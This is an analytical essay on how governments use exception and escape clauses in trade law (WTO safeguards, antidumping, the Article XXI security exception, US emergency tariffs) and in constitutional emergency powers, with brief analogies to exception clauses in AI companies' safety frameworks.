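Bown attributes the unexpectedly low use of the safeguard clause to another reform, which reduced the penalties for using the alternatives too. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could face retaliation out of proportion to the harm it had done. The WTO's dispute rules limit retaliation to the amount of the harm, which is about what a government would owe in compensation for using a safeguard honestly. So a government that imposes a baseless antidumping duty and loses the dispute is no worse off than if it had used the safeguard clause. If nobody complains, or if it wins, it faces no penalty.

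An invented example illustrates the size of this advantage. Suppose protection for an industry costs foreign exporters $10 million a year, and imports have risen only relative to domestic production. A four-year safeguard could bring $40 million of retaliation. If the importing country uses a dubious antidumping duty instead, the exporters' government must win a dispute before it can retaliate. If that takes two years and has a 40% chance of success, the expected retaliation over the remaining two years is 40% of $20 million, or $8 million.

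If imports have risen in absolute terms, trading partners can retaliate against the safeguard only from the fourth year, and the retaliation amounts to $10 million. The safeguard then costs nearly the same as antidumping, so the expected retaliation alone would hardly explain a strong preference for antidumping.

Bown gives other reasons why governments use antidumping duties. An antidumping duty lets a government blame foreigners for an industry's troubles. It is especially attractive against small countries, because their markets are too small for their retaliation to hurt. Governments can also negotiate prices with exporters in an antidumping case, but not under the safeguards agreement.

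Bown concludes that further reducing the compensation governments owe for using safeguards would achieve little, since in many cases they already owed none for the first three years. To get governments to use the official exception, the WTO would have to make the other routes less attractive. One of Bown's proposals is to hold disputed antidumping duties in escrow and refund them to the exporting side if they turn out to be unlawful.

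### What happened after negotiators closed an exit

Voluntary export restraints were a common way to settle trade conflicts before the 1995 agreement banned them. Exporters received higher prices as compensation, and both governments avoided a round of retaliation.

Antidumping rules allowed deals similar to voluntary restraints. An investigating government may drop a case if the foreign firm promises to raise its prices. The higher prices reduce imports and earn the exporter more on each sale. Bown cites work by Michael Moore showing that these price promises can do even more economic harm than the voluntary restraints did.

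Settlements of antidumping disputes can have a similar effect. When Switzerland complained about Australian duties on coated paper, Australia ended the duties and refunded the revenue to the exporting side. The duties had still discouraged imports while they were in place. Bown calls this a "conditional" restraint, because exporters receive the money only if the importing government expects to lose the case.

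Bown's evidence here comes from rules, incentives and individual disputes. It shows that governments had an easy substitute for the old restraints, but Bown does not count how many came back as price promises, so the size of the shift is unknown. Bown also warns against abolishing antidumping duties, because inventive policymakers would probably move to something worse.

Steel trade provides a clearer recent case of one route replacing another. The EU's steel safeguard expired in 2026, and in July the EU changed its tariff promises on some steel products. Japan told the WTO's safeguards committee that the change seemed intended to keep restrictions equivalent to the old ones. The EU replied that the new measure was not a safeguard. Japan and South Korea raised similar concerns about the United Kingdom, which gave the same answer.

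Both governments were relying on GATT Article XXVIII, which lets a member permanently change its tariff promises by renegotiating them. This route also has a downside, because affected exporters may withdraw equivalent concessions. The WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026) records that members gave exporters until July 2027 to withdraw concessions in the EU's case, and that China observed more and more members negotiating under the article.

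The British proposal would raise tariff ceilings to as much as 50% on 388 categories of steel products. According to the Financial Express, Britain said this would give it room to raise other tariffs later if necessary. That room would be new binding overhang, which Britain could use without invoking any exception. A register of safeguards would show that two large exceptions had ended on time.

### Does escape have to be expensive?

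Models of optimal escape clauses often rely on a penalty to discourage overuse. In *Seeking Escape* (2009), the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc compared this idea with the GATT's archives. He found that members largely gave up on compensation after the 1950s and relied instead on checking whether the government seeking escape really faced exceptional circumstances.

For most of the GATT's history, governments that used Article XIX seldom paid compensation, yet they did not use it constantly. This is a serious problem for the claim that an escape clause without a fee will inevitably lead to constant use. Checking the circumstances may have limited its use, as a penalty does in the models. An AI policy could copy this by letting a developer use an exception without charge once an outside reviewer confirms that a rival has released a comparable model without safeguards.

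But the low number of uses doesn't prove that the checks worked. Governments could use antidumping duties and voluntary restraints instead, so they might have avoided Article XIX under almost any rules.

The threat of retaliation may also have discouraged governments even when nobody carried it out. In an earlier study of the GATT period, Bown found evidence that trading partners' capacity to retaliate influenced whether governments chose safeguards or measures that led to disputes, which suggests that the right to retaliate still had some force. Governments may have used the clause mainly when they expected no demand for compensation. The archives would then contain few cases of compensation even though the threat still mattered.

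Proving a claim is also a burden, because the government must hold an investigation and publicly admit that its industry is losing to fair competition. Pelc's finding therefore counts against the view that users must compensate those they harm to keep an exception from becoming routine, but it is compatible with the weaker view that some burden is needed.

### More exceptions and lower tariffs

A country can use more exceptions and still have less protection overall. Suppose a country imports 1,000 products and will accept a tariff no lower than 15% on all of them if the agreement allows no exceptions, but will accept 5% if it does. It signs the agreement with exceptions and later uses them to raise the tariff on 50 products to 25%. It has used 50 exceptions rather than none, but its average tariff is 6% instead of 15%.

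The country would have to make exceptions for 500 products before the average tariff returned to 15%. If the exceptional tariffs were 100%, it would take about 105 products. Bown and Crowley report that American antidumping and safeguard measures covered 4–6% of imported product categories between 1997 and 2006, which would be 40–60 products in the example. A simple average understates the harm, though, because industries tend to seek protection where imports are growing fastest.

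The example assumes that the exceptions caused the whole fall from 15% to 5%. If the country would have agreed to 5% without them, the exceptions only raised the average from 5% to 6%. The case for escape clauses in trade therefore depends on whether they lead governments to promise more.

The most direct evidence comes from Kucik and Reinhardt, who found that countries with an antidumping law made tighter tariff promises. They treat such a law as giving a country access to the trade system's main exception, because a government cannot easily use that exception without one.

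These countries also charged lower tariffs, again after a correction for the fact that WTO membership encourages such laws. A government could make a strict promise and then undo it with exceptions, so the lower tariffs are stronger evidence of freer trade than the promise alone. They are not conclusive, because ordinary tariff rates usually leave out antidumping duties. Some unmeasured difference, such as a more capable civil service, could also lead a country both to write an antidumping law and to open its markets, and a statistical correction can deal with this only if its assumptions hold.

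Crowley's finding that deeper tariff cuts are linked to more safeguard investigations also bears on this question. The study uses a statistical model designed for counts in which a few countries account for many of the cases. The results below use different samples and ways of counting.

| Sample and period | What Crowley counted | Size of the additional tariff cut | Predicted number, compared with an average cut |
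|---|---|---|---|
| 41 mostly developing countries, 1995–2000 | Investigations | 4.3 percentage points | 1.9 times as many |
| The same sample, 1995–2000 | Investigations | 10 percentage points | 4.5 times as many |
| Smaller sample, 1995–2005 | Products investigated | 5.5 percentage points | 3.9 times as many |
| 62 countries, without steel, 1995–2005 | Products investigated | 4.7 percentage points | 2.1 times as many |

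Crowley attributes the unstable link in the full sample of 62 countries to rich members such as the United States and the EU, which used safeguards fairly heavily despite making only small average tariff cuts. The tariff data are also imperfect because they record the rates countries charged before and after the Round, whereas a safeguard lets a government exceed the rate it promised.

Crowley also tested whether safeguards work as insurance against economic shocks. Countries with more volatile growth or exchange rates did not open more investigations. But national figures may be too coarse to show an insurance effect, because a safeguard protects a single industry, which can be in trouble while the rest of the economy is stable.

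A study of India by Bown and Tovar, which Crowley cites, compares products instead of countries. India used safeguards and antidumping duties more often on products whose tariffs it had cut heavily in the 1990s. Differences between countries, such as the quality of their officials, can't explain this pattern. Like Crowley's results, though, the study can't show that India made the cuts because it had an escape route.

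All these results are consistent with exceptions making governments willing to promise more. Kucik and Reinhardt's study comes closest to showing that exceptions cause deeper promises, while the others mostly show that heavier use of exceptions can accompany greater openness to trade.

The economists Robert Staiger and Guido Tabellini have described how an exception could do harm before anyone uses it. If firms expect the government to protect them, they have less reason to move money and workers out of a failing industry. The industry is then in worse shape when imports arrive, and its claim of serious injury is more likely to be true. In later empirical work, they found no direct evidence that the American escape clause had weakened the government's commitment to open trade. They did find signs that GATT rules helped governments keep their promises, which Crowley treats as indirect support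 for the worry about exceptions.

Safeguards are also supposed to give industries time to recover. A 1982 review by the US International Trade Commission, which examines safeguard requests, found that most safeguards only slowed an industry's decline. Some succeeded, as when the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson received protection in 1983 and refitted its factories. But American producers of one type of stainless steel received a safeguard in 1976 and another in 1983.

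## What happens when the user of an exception judges its own case?

A government that wants to use a trade safeguard must first investigate and show that imports have injured an industry. The GATT requires much less for national security measures. Article XXI lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", as long as the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to trade in arms and military supplies, or is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The government owes no compensation and doesn't have to set an end date.

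Negotiators agreed on that wording in 1947, and it is still in force. Governments used the exception sparingly for about 70 years and then, from about 2017, much more freely. Because the wording stayed the same, this history helps to show how much a written exception by itself affects how often governments use it.

### Who decides whether there is an emergency?

Lawyers disagree about how much the words "which it considers" cover. On the narrowest reading, a government decides only whether its action is necessary. A broader reading also lets it decide which of its interests count as essential security interests. The broadest lets it decide whether there is an emergency at all, so no tribunal could contradict a government that declared one, even on trivial grounds. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2022) said the United States had held for over 70 years that WTO dispute panels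 cannot review questions of national security.

No panel ruled on the issue until 2019. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. When Ukraine complained, Russia argued that Article XXI prevented the panel from reviewing the matter, and the United States also argued against review. The panel disagreed in its report, the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). It reasoned that the three headings are meant to limit a government's discretion, and would not do so if the same government decided whether they applied.

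The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes do not qualify. The negotiating records supported this reading. The drafters wanted governments to have "some latitude" in judging their own security interests, but listed the permitted circumstances to prevent abuse.

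Once an emergency exists, though, a government can generally define its own essential interests, as long as it does so in good faith, and it alone decides which measures are necessary. A panel checks only whether the measures could plausibly protect those interests. The further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more precisely the government must explain what it is protecting.

Russia explained very little. It described its emergency partly through a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country. The panel called Russia's account of its interests "minimally satisfactory" because the UN General Assembly had already recognised that the situation involved armed conflict. Russia therefore won the case, although the panel rejected its claim that it alone could judge its use of the exception.

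After this ruling, a state that invokes Article XXI can decide for itself how to respond, but not whether the exception has been triggered. An AI company's safety framework could divide the decisions in the same way, with an outside reviewer checking the trigger and the company choosing which of its own safeguards to relax. A framework that leaves both decisions to the company is closer to the position of Russia and the United States, who wanted the state to make both.

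### Why governments held back for decades

Nobody can count the early uses of Article XXI exactly, and its use looks rarer than it was because some governments invoked it without reporting it. When the European Communities, Canada and Australia suspended imports from Argentina during the Falklands War in 1982, the Communities told other GATT members that such measures needed no notification, justification or approval. Canada added that many governments had acted similarly for political reasons, and that only the GATT's examination of the matter was unprecedented.

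Even so, governments rarely invoked the exception in its first 70 years, according to Steil and Harding (2024) in *Soaring Abuse of "National Security" Exceptions Has Wrecked the Multilateral Trading System*. The 2019 panel reviewed past practice and found that most uses of the emergency heading concerned armed conflicts or acute international crises, and that few were disguised protectionism.

Governments showed this restraint even though the formal rules did little to stop them from abusing the exception. Until 1989, GATT members set up dispute panels by consensus, so a government accused of abuse could block the case. In 1975, Sweden introduced import quotas on shoes and rubber boots, arguing that it needed enough domestic production to supply its people in a war. Other governments doubted this argument but did not stop the quotas. Sweden announced in 1977 that it would end the quotas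 on leather and plastic shoes.

An American dispute from 1951 suggests why governments held back. Congress had restricted dairy imports, citing "essential security interests", and eleven countries objected. A senior US agriculture official warned a Senate committee that using the security exception to protect a few products would give other countries "a good excuse" to shut out American farm goods. The United States eventually admitted the restrictions broke GATT rules. In response, the other members authorised the Netherlands to limit imports of American flour, and renewed that permission every year until 1959.

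A numerical example illustrates the official's reasoning. Suppose ten countries trade with each other. Each gains 3 if it uses the exception as cover for ordinary protectionism, and loses 1 for every other country that does the same. If a country expects the other nine to copy it, abusing the exception would leave it with 3 − 9 = −6, compared with 0 if everyone holds back, so it holds back. But if the other nine are already abusing the exception, the country gets −9 by holding back and −6 by joining in, so it joins in. The same clause can therefore go almost unused for decades and then become common once governments stop expecting restraint from each other.

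Another explanation is that GATT members seldom needed an exception. A member could keep a measure in place by blocking the adoption of a ruling against it. It could also use voluntary export restraints or antidumping duties, which offered protection without requiring it to claim a security threat.

Two American measures against Nicaragua show that invoking the exception could change a panel's finding but make little difference to whether the United States restricted trade. In 1983, the United States cut Nicaragua's sugar quota to reduce the money available for Nicaragua's military build-up. It declined to invoke any exception, and it kept the cut after a panel found that it had broken the rules. In 1985, it imposed a full trade embargo and invoked Article XXI. It agreed to a panel only on the condition that the panel could not examine that claim, and the panel concluded that it could find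 the United States neither in compliance nor in breach.

### What changed from about 2017

In 2018, the United States imposed tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium from many countries. It used Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which covers imports that threaten national security, and defended the tariffs at the WTO under Article XXI. Pinchis-Paulsen's *Trade Multilateralism and U.S. National Security* describes the number of WTO disputes involving national security in this period as unprecedented.

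In a related practice, WTO members notify each other of proposed product regulations that may affect trade, and state each regulation's purpose. Steil and Harding counted 95 notifications in 2024 that cited national security, a record. Countries with low or lower-middle incomes submitted 66 of them, up from almost none in 2019. Before 2017, notifications citing national security typically concerned goods like weapons and signal-jamming equipment, but recent ones cover cocoa beans, animal feed and doorframes.

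These notifications are not formal uses of Article XXI. The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade refers to national security separately, so a government can cite national security without departing from any rule. A change in how officials fill in the forms would also raise the count. The figures are good evidence that governments now talk about security more readily, but they don't measure how often governments break trade rules.

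Steil and Harding blame the United States for using the exception widely and for blocking appointments to the Appellate Body, which let other governments copy its use of the exception with little risk. The blockade may explain why the practice spread, but it is a weaker explanation for how it began, because the steel tariffs came more than a year before the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals. Still, American officials had been blocking appointments since 2017, so they could have foreseen that appeals would stop.

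In December 2022, WTO panels ruled on the US steel and aluminium tariffs in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The United States had pointed to worldwide overcapacity in both industries, but the panels did not accept that this was an emergency in international relations. CSIS's *The WTO Panel Report on Chinese Tariffs* notes that the United States lost all four cases.

The United States rejected the rulings and left the tariffs in place. In January 2023, it appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no judges to hear the case. It also appealed a ruling against its labelling of Hong Kong goods as Chinese (Larson 2023, *US appeals WTO verdicts on steel tariffs*). According to the law firm Wiley's *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*, the appeals put the steel disputes on hold indefinitely, so the United States had no duty to change anything.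 It also said it would seek an official interpretation of Article XXI from the WTO's members.

The security claim also helped the United States, even though it failed. Kobayashi (2024), in *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminium Products*, explains why the panel in China's case did not treat the tariffs as safeguards. The safeguards agreement excludes measures taken under other GATT provisions, and the panel asked only whether the tariffs fell within the subject matter of the security exception, not whether they met its conditions. The tariffs were therefore not subject to the investigations, time limits and retaliation rights that apply to safeguards. China had retaliated on the theory that the tariffs were really safeguards, and a later panel ruled against China.

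The United States used security tariffs more after the rulings. By February 2026, Flexport's *The End of IEEPA Tariffs* listed Section 232 duties of 50% on steel, aluminium and copper and 25% on cars and heavier vehicles, as well as duties on furniture and timber. Nine more investigations were open.

### The emergency tariffs of 2025

A similar dispute arose inside the United States. The Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs, but the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 gives the president broad economic powers once he has declared a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act. In 2025, President Donald Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs, including 10% on all imports and higher rates for about 60 countries (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*).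 The trade deficits had existed for decades, which is unusual for an emergency.

Importers sued, and two lower courts ruled that the Act did not authorise these tariffs. On 20 February, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The ruling did not depend on whether trade deficits or drug trafficking were real emergencies, because it held that the president could not use the Act for tariffs at all. But Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that courts should be sceptical when presidents rely on alleged emergencies to take over powers reserved for Congress, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026).

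The WTO panel in Russia's case checked whether an emergency existed and largely left the choice of measures to the government, whereas the Supreme Court limited the measures and let the declared emergencies stand. Either kind of review can restrain the user of an exception, but judges who only limit the measures don't have to decide what counts as an emergency.

Trump replaced the tariffs within days. On 24 February, a 10% tariff on most imports took effect under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which covers balance-of-payments problems and limits such tariffs to 150 days. In July, shortly before that tariff expired, Trump ordered tariffs of 50% on some Canadian goods under Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which covers discrimination against American commerce. Mondaq's *Canada Trade* (2026) notes that no president had ever used that power.

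| Power | Enacted | First used for tariffs | Years without that use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | 1977 | 2025 | 48 |
| Section 122 | 1974 | 2026 | 52 |
| Section 338 | 1930 | 2026 | 96 |

The longer-term replacement is Section 301 of the 1974 Act, which covers unfair foreign trade practices. It requires an investigation, findings and public comment, and its tariffs expire after four years unless the government renews them. But the government imposing the tariffs also makes the findings. Mondaq's *Business Impact Of New US Section 301 Tariffs On Thailand* (2026) describes an investigation that USTR began in March into whether 60 trading partners failed to ban imports made with forced labour. News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026) reports that the result was tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on 60 countries. The procedure added delay and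 a public record, but the government seems to have found against every partner it investigated.

On 25 November, USTR proposed further Section 301 tariffs on 14 economies, this time over excess manufacturing capacity. Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) compares the main proposed rates with the emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down. Six rates are the same, six are one to five percentage points lower, and two, for Singapore and Vietnam, are higher. The proposals are open to comment and may change.

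### Did the permission cause the use?

Article XXI's wording stayed the same, so the wording alone cannot explain why governments began using it more. If a self-judging exception were enough to make departures common, governments would have used Article XXI heavily by the 1950s. The three American tariff powers support the same conclusion, since presidents did not use them for 48 to 96 years.

Weaker political restraint fits the timing better. It would explain why one administration took up three unrelated powers in about 18 months, and why security claims spread to other countries after the United States made them. But nobody measures restraint directly. Researchers mostly infer it from the low use it is supposed to explain, although the 1951 warning is independent evidence that officials did think this way.

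Security conditions also worsened, and some of the new claims were genuine responses to that. Russia's dispute with Ukraine, for example, involved an armed conflict. But worsening security does not explain why national security claims extended to doorframes.

The permission still mattered. The president could impose the 2025 tariffs quickly because a law appeared to allow them, and he might have held back for longer if he had needed Congress to pass a new one. A better test of how much the permission mattered is what happened when judges rejected it.

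The 2022 WTO rulings had no visible effect on the tariffs, but the Supreme Court's ruling did. Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down*, reports that monthly tariff revenue fell about 30%, from a peak of more than $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March and April 2026. The government also had to refund importers. Other causes may explain part of the drop, and the November proposals would restore much of the old system. Losing the emergency power reduced the tariffs for a time and made them slower to impose, but the government found another legal route for most of the departures.

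A self-judging competitor clause in an AI company's safety framework could follow the same course as Article XXI. It might go unused for years while companies worry about their reputations or about how rivals would respond. Its disuse would be weak evidence that the clause was safe, because one large developer's decision to use it could change what all the others expect.

Some trade lawyers would stop judging security claims. A government could invoke Article XXI without review, but any country harmed by the measure could immediately retaliate to the same extent. Like the penalty in Rosendorff and Milner's model, retaliation would penalize use of the exception without requiring a ruling on the government's reasons. It would have done little for Nicaragua in 1985, because the American embargo left it with no American trade to restrict.

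## Do written emergency powers lead to more emergencies?

All WTO members share one security exception, so comparing them can't show what would happen without it. National constitutions allow a better comparison. About nine in ten contain emergency powers, which vary widely in how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much power it then gains.

### What an emergency constitution contains

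In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) use "emergency constitution" to mean the parts of a constitution that say who can declare an emergency and on what grounds, who must approve the declaration, and who gets which powers. They leave out ordinary statutes and unwritten conventions, which matters for their results.

France adopted the first modern emergency provisions in 1795, and 171 countries had them by 2013. Only 17 countries have dropped them, and all but Austria later adopted new ones.

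The head of state usually declares the emergency, and the legislature is the most common approving body. In 1950, the average constitution named about one of six possible grounds for an emergency, which include war, internal security and natural disasters. In 2011, it named 1.7. During an emergency, most governments may restrict movement, assembly and the press, and some may also dissolve parliament or seize property. The Roman Republic's emergency powers lapsed after six months, but most modern constitutions don't set a time limit that only the legislature can extend.

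| Provision | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state may declare an emergency | 59% (1950) | 81% (2017) |
| Another body must approve it | 44% (1950) | 56% (2017) |
| Time limit, with extensions subject to the legislature | 19% (1979) | 36% (2017) |
| Government may suspend rights | 70% (1950) | 69% (2017) |
| Some rights can never be suspended | 5% (1979) | 26% (2010) |

Bjørnskov and Voigt turn these provisions into an index from 0 to 1, where 1 means no effective limits on the executive. Half of it measures how easy it is to declare an emergency, based on who declares it, who approves it and what grounds are allowed. The other half measures the powers the government gains, based on whether it can dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and censor the media or seize property without due compensation.

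For example, suppose a prime minister can declare an emergency only for war or natural disasters, and parliament must approve. The constitution gets the maximum for who can declare an emergency and zero for both approval and permitted grounds, so it scores 0.33 for ease. If the prime minister needed no approval and could cite any "general danger", it would score 1. The average score on the whole index is 0.31 for both democracies and autocracies, so the index is a poor indicator of how restrained a government is in practice.

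### Countries with and without emergency provisions

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why do governments call a state of emergency?*, studied the emergencies that governments declared between 1985 and 2014, a period in which at least 137 countries declared one or more. Countries without emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies significantly more often than countries with them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if writing these powers down encouraged their use.

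This result only compares how often the two groups declared emergencies, without adjusting for other differences between them. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) restates it as if it held with all else equal, which is a stronger claim. The summary of the updated study, *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024), repeats the other main findings but not this one.

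A bigger problem for anyone drafting an exception is that countries without constitutional emergency provisions usually have written emergency powers in ordinary statutes. Japan's 1947 constitution makes no provision for emergencies because of past abuse, according to WFD, a British body that supports democracy abroad. But in April 2020 the government declared a COVID-19 emergency under a statute. The comparison is therefore mostly between powers that are hard to amend and powers that a parliamentary majority can quickly rewrite. It suggests that where an exception is written matters, but it can't show what would happen if there were no exception.

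Several other differences could explain the gap. Only about a tenth of countries lack constitutional provisions, so a few that declare emergencies often could raise the group's average. Those countries may also suffer more disasters. And an emergency declared under a statute may be less serious than one that suspends constitutional rights. It might only release relief money after a flood, for example. Counting the two equally would make countries that rely on statutes look more reckless than they are.

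Comparing countries that have constitutional emergency provisions is more informative. Where declaring an emergency was easier, governments declared more of them over natural disasters, but not over political turmoil such as coups and insurrections.

One explanation is that a government facing an insurrection has so much to gain from emergency powers that an extra vote in parliament won't deter it. After a flood, it gains less and can often manage without a declaration, so a tedious procedure may deter it. In the earlier example of 100 actors, too, making an exception easier or harder to use affected only those for whom the benefit and the difficulty were nearly equal. If this is right, procedure mainly prevents less important uses. An AI company that must get its board's approval for an exception might stop using it for minor delays but still use it when a rival threatens its business.

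Elections can also restrain governments. In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020), Bjørnskov and Voigt studied 79 countries with Western-style constitutions and found that governments were less likely to declare emergencies in election years, presumably because they expected voters to disapprove.

### When governments break their own emergency rules

Procedure may also fail to reduce emergencies over political turmoil because governments ignore it. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations and classed 115 (13%) as unlawful. The 2024 book version describes three kinds of violation: declaring an emergency improperly, exceeding the government's powers during it, and keeping it going past the constitutional limit. Emergencies over political turmoil were more likely to be unlawful than those over natural disasters,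 and autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies.

Bjørnskov and colleagues also found that an emergency was more likely to be unconstitutional if a second chamber of parliament had to approve it. This may mean that strict exceptions push some governments into breaking the rules, but a strict rule can raise the unconstitutional share of emergencies while reducing their total number. Suppose a country would have 20 emergencies under a loose rule, 2 of them unconstitutional. Under a stricter rule, it gives up 5 of the 18 constitutional ones and declares another of them without the required vote. It now has 15 emergencies, 3 of them unconstitutional, so the unconstitutional share has doubled from 10% to 20%.

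The pandemic produced a different pattern. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and also more likely under more permissive constitutions. If strict rules were the main reason for breaches, countries with permissive constitutions should have had fewer. Oddly, unlawful behaviour was also more common where the rule of law was better, perhaps because courts and journalists in those countries were better at exposing it.

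Bjørnskov and Voigt report that, among disasters of similar type and size, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers. They take this as a sign that governments use the powers for their own benefit. But the pattern was the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency. Powers that nobody had activated can hardly have caused the deaths, so some other feature of these countries may be responsible.

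*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), which studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016, found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The crisis itself and leaders who already wanted more power may explain part of this. *Introduction* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) adds that countries take longer to return to normal when an emergency gives the executive much more power.

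### One shock, many governments

Governments usually declare emergencies over different events, which makes their decisions hard to compare. In early 2020, however, nearly all of them faced the same virus. Bjørnskov and Voigt counted 99 governments that had declared an emergency by 10 May. The CCPR Centre's figure is lower, at almost 80, partly because there is no agreed definition of a declaration.

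Bjørnskov and Voigt followed 158 countries day by day until each declared an emergency or the study ended. The powers a constitution granted in an emergency strongly predicted whether the government would declare one. A score 0.1 higher on the half of the index measuring those powers was associated with about 2.3 times the daily odds of declaring. How easy the constitution made it to declare had no clear effect overall. In one of their models, ease appeared to matter more in democracies, but the estimate for democracies alone was too imprecise to confirm this.

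This differs from their earlier finding that easier procedures led governments to declare more emergencies over natural disasters. The pandemic was also a natural disaster, but it was so serious that many parliaments would probably have approved an emergency. The need for approval may therefore have deterred few governments.

In Bjørnskov and Voigt's estimates, governments were significantly more likely to declare an emergency as recorded infections rose, but hospital capacity made no difference. The first result contradicts their conclusion that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant to whether governments declared. It is safer to conclude that governments responded both to the disease and to the powers they could gain.

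Some governments didn't need to declare an emergency because they could rule by decree. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees instead, and India imposed its national lockdown by decree without involving parliament. The table shows the share of governments that declared an emergency, comparing those above and below the median for each kind of power.

| | Weak decree powers | Strong decree powers |
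|---|---|---|
| Democracies, few emergency powers | 79% | 41% |
| Democracies, many emergency powers | 79% | 60% |
| Autocracies, few emergency powers | 18% | 45% |
| Autocracies, many emergency powers | 57% | 20% |

Democracies with strong decree powers declared fewer emergencies, as we would expect if governments use decrees instead of declaring emergencies. Autocracies with many emergency powers fit this pattern, but those with few were more likely to declare an emergency if they had strong decree powers. The table also doesn't adjust for other differences between countries. Still, a count of declared emergencies would miss India, which had one of the strictest lockdowns in the world without declaring an emergency.

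Governments that had declared an emergency were also no more likely than others to act against journalists, for instance by arresting them or restricting their reporting.

### Which states admit to suspending rights?

Derogating from a human rights treaty requires public notice to other states, which declaring a domestic emergency does not. Hafner-Burton and colleagues identified 1,193 cases between 1977 and 2007 in which a country had an emergency in a given year and belonged to a treaty that allowed it to derogate. Countries derogated in about 20% of these cases.

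The odds of derogating were roughly twice as high for stable democracies as for other countries. They were also about twice as high for countries whose courts could review the executive's actions as for countries whose courts could not. Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that these governments derogate to gain time with voters and judges at home. By filing a notice, a government tells them that the restrictions are lawful and temporary, and gives them a standard to hold it to later. A government that fears neither voters nor judges has little reason to file one, because it can violate the treaty without consequences. The countries that formally derogate most often may therefore be the ones that take the rule most seriously.

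States that derogated once were far more likely to do so again. Using an exception may make the next use easier, but there are other possible explanations. Some of the repetition is one long derogation, because Hafner-Burton and colleagues counted a state as derogating in every year that an earlier notice remained in force. Wars and insurgencies also last for years. Autocracies and countries with weak courts tended to keep derogations in place for a long time, whereas stable democracies and countries with strong courts did so only when political violence was extreme. Peru filed 264 of the 586 derogations in the data, with a surge in the early 1990s around President Alberto Fujimori's seizure of power.

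The pandemic tested whether states that had derogated before would do so again in a new kind of emergency. Comstock (2026), in *Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19*, found that about 20 of the 173 states bound by the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights derogated between January 2020 and February 2021. States with a history of derogating were more likely to do so, even though the earlier derogations had mostly concerned conflicts and unrest. This is better evidence of habit than repeated derogation within one long war, but it may still reflect lasting features of a country rather than the effect of earlier use. Peru's constitution, for example, requires derogations to be updated every 60 days. Some states also derogated for the first time during the pandemic.

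Comstock also found that states were more likely to derogate as global deaths rose and as the World Health Organization issued more statements about the virus. Measures of how badly a state's own population was affected generally didn't predict derogation. States seem to have relied partly on international signals to judge whether the trigger had been met.

*Pandemic Pass?* notes that the states that derogated over COVID-19 did not fit the earlier finding that democracies derogate most. States that derogated and set a time limit generally kept to it. States that imposed emergency measures without derogating were more likely to adopt discriminatory policies, to violate rights that can never be suspended, and to set no end date. This counts against the idea that formal exceptions are mainly a cover for abuse, though it doesn't prove that derogating made states behave better, since states that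 meant to behave well may have been more willing to give notice.

### Should officials break the law openly instead?

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the legal scholar Oren Gross proposes an alternative to writing emergency powers down. He argues that officials should act outside the law when they believe a catastrophe requires it, openly admit it, and let the public decide afterwards whether to approve. Approval might be re-election, a pardon or a law that shields them from punishment. If the public disapproves, the officials face the ordinary consequences of breaking the law.

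Abraham Lincoln did something like this at the start of the Civil War in 1861. He enlarged the army without authorisation from Congress, then asked Congress to approve what he had done, and it did.

Part of Gross's argument is that powers a legislature creates for a crisis tend to stay in the law and be used for new purposes, whereas an openly illegal act leaves the rule unchanged. Uncertainty about punishment is also meant to deter officials, who have less to fear when they can cite a statute than when they might go to prison and so would break the law only if the need seemed overwhelming.

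*Permanent Emergency* gives some support to the first point. It argues that many democracies assume emergencies will end but give no institution the means to end them. It also describes how France turned exceptional measures adopted after terrorist attacks into ordinary law.

Critics reply that Gross relies on the public to restrain officials when it is least likely to do so. Frightened people may approve almost anything, especially if the victims belong to an unpopular minority, and officials have good reason to hide what they did. The public's judgment also comes too late to protect people who have already been detained or killed.

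Critics propose writing better rules instead. The constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed an "escalator", under which each extension of an emergency needs a larger majority in the legislature. A simple majority would be enough at first, then 60%, 70% and finally 80%. At 80%, 21 members of a 100-seat chamber could end the emergency by voting against an extension.

Gross can respond that the institutions meant to enforce such rules are also weak in a crisis. Legislators answer to the same frightened public, and courts tend to defer to the executive early on, when the most serious abuses may occur. The critics can reply that legislators who must vote every few months at least get a chance to reconsider once the fear has passed. Bjørnskov and Voigt side with the critics and recommend strict time limits, automatic expiry of laws passed during an emergency, and court review afterwards.

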